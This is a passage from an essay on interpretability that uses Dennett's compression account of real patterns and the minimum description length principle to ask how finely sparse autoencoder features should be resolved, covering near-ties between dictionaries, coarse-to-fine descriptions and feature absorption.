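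Dennett also defines patterns by compression. A pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a verbatim copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. His examples are 900-dot pictures of black and white bars with varying amounts of noise. If 10% of the dots have the wrong color, listing the errors takes about 422 bits, so "bars, with these exceptions" is much shorter than the 900 bits of a verbatim copy. At 25%, the list takes about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. At 50%, the description is no shorter than a verbatim copy.

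Two observers may see different patterns in one picture. One might describe it with a simple rule that takes 50 bits and gets 10% of the dots wrong, and the other with an elaborate rule that takes 250 bits and gets 4% wrong. Including the bits needed to correct the errors, the descriptions take about 472 and 468 bits. The elaborate rule is therefore better under the minimum description length principle, but only by four bits, and a small change of code would reverse the order. Dennett considers both patterns real, and thinks the choice between them depends on how much error the observer can tolerate and what the prediction is for. He was writing about belief, and argued that two ways of attributing beliefs to a person might both predict the person's behavior well but disagree in places, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

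This doesn't mean that every pattern counts, since most proposed patterns don't compress the data at all. The view fits near-ties well, such as the "Boats" image, for which dictionaries of 20 and 170 vectors gave almost equally short messages. It is less convincing as a complete account of features, because a network is also a mechanism that researchers can intervene on. An intervention can expose a lookup table, for example, even if the table compresses well. But interventions may also support more than one description. If some later layers respond to any dog and others only to one breed, both the coarse and the fine description pick out something the network uses.

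One could then let the resolution vary instead of looking for the right one. A reader could start with a coarse description and add detail where needed. In the example with two breeds, the sender can first say whether a dog is present and then add the breed. As with animals and birds, the two stages together take no more bits than the best exact code. The tolerance then determines where a reader stops, and no longer which dictionary is correct.

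Zooming in from a coarse description to a finer one works smoothly only if the best coarse description is part of the best fine one, and it isn't always. Splitting some of the arcs in the best cover of a circle by eight equal arcs doesn't give the best cover by eighteen, and two schemes for storing a random walk may have no cuts in common. The evidence for sparse autoencoders is mixed. Most of the latents that Peng and colleagues studied persisted in wider dictionaries, but zooming in on a latent affected by absorption would show that its coarse label was wrong.
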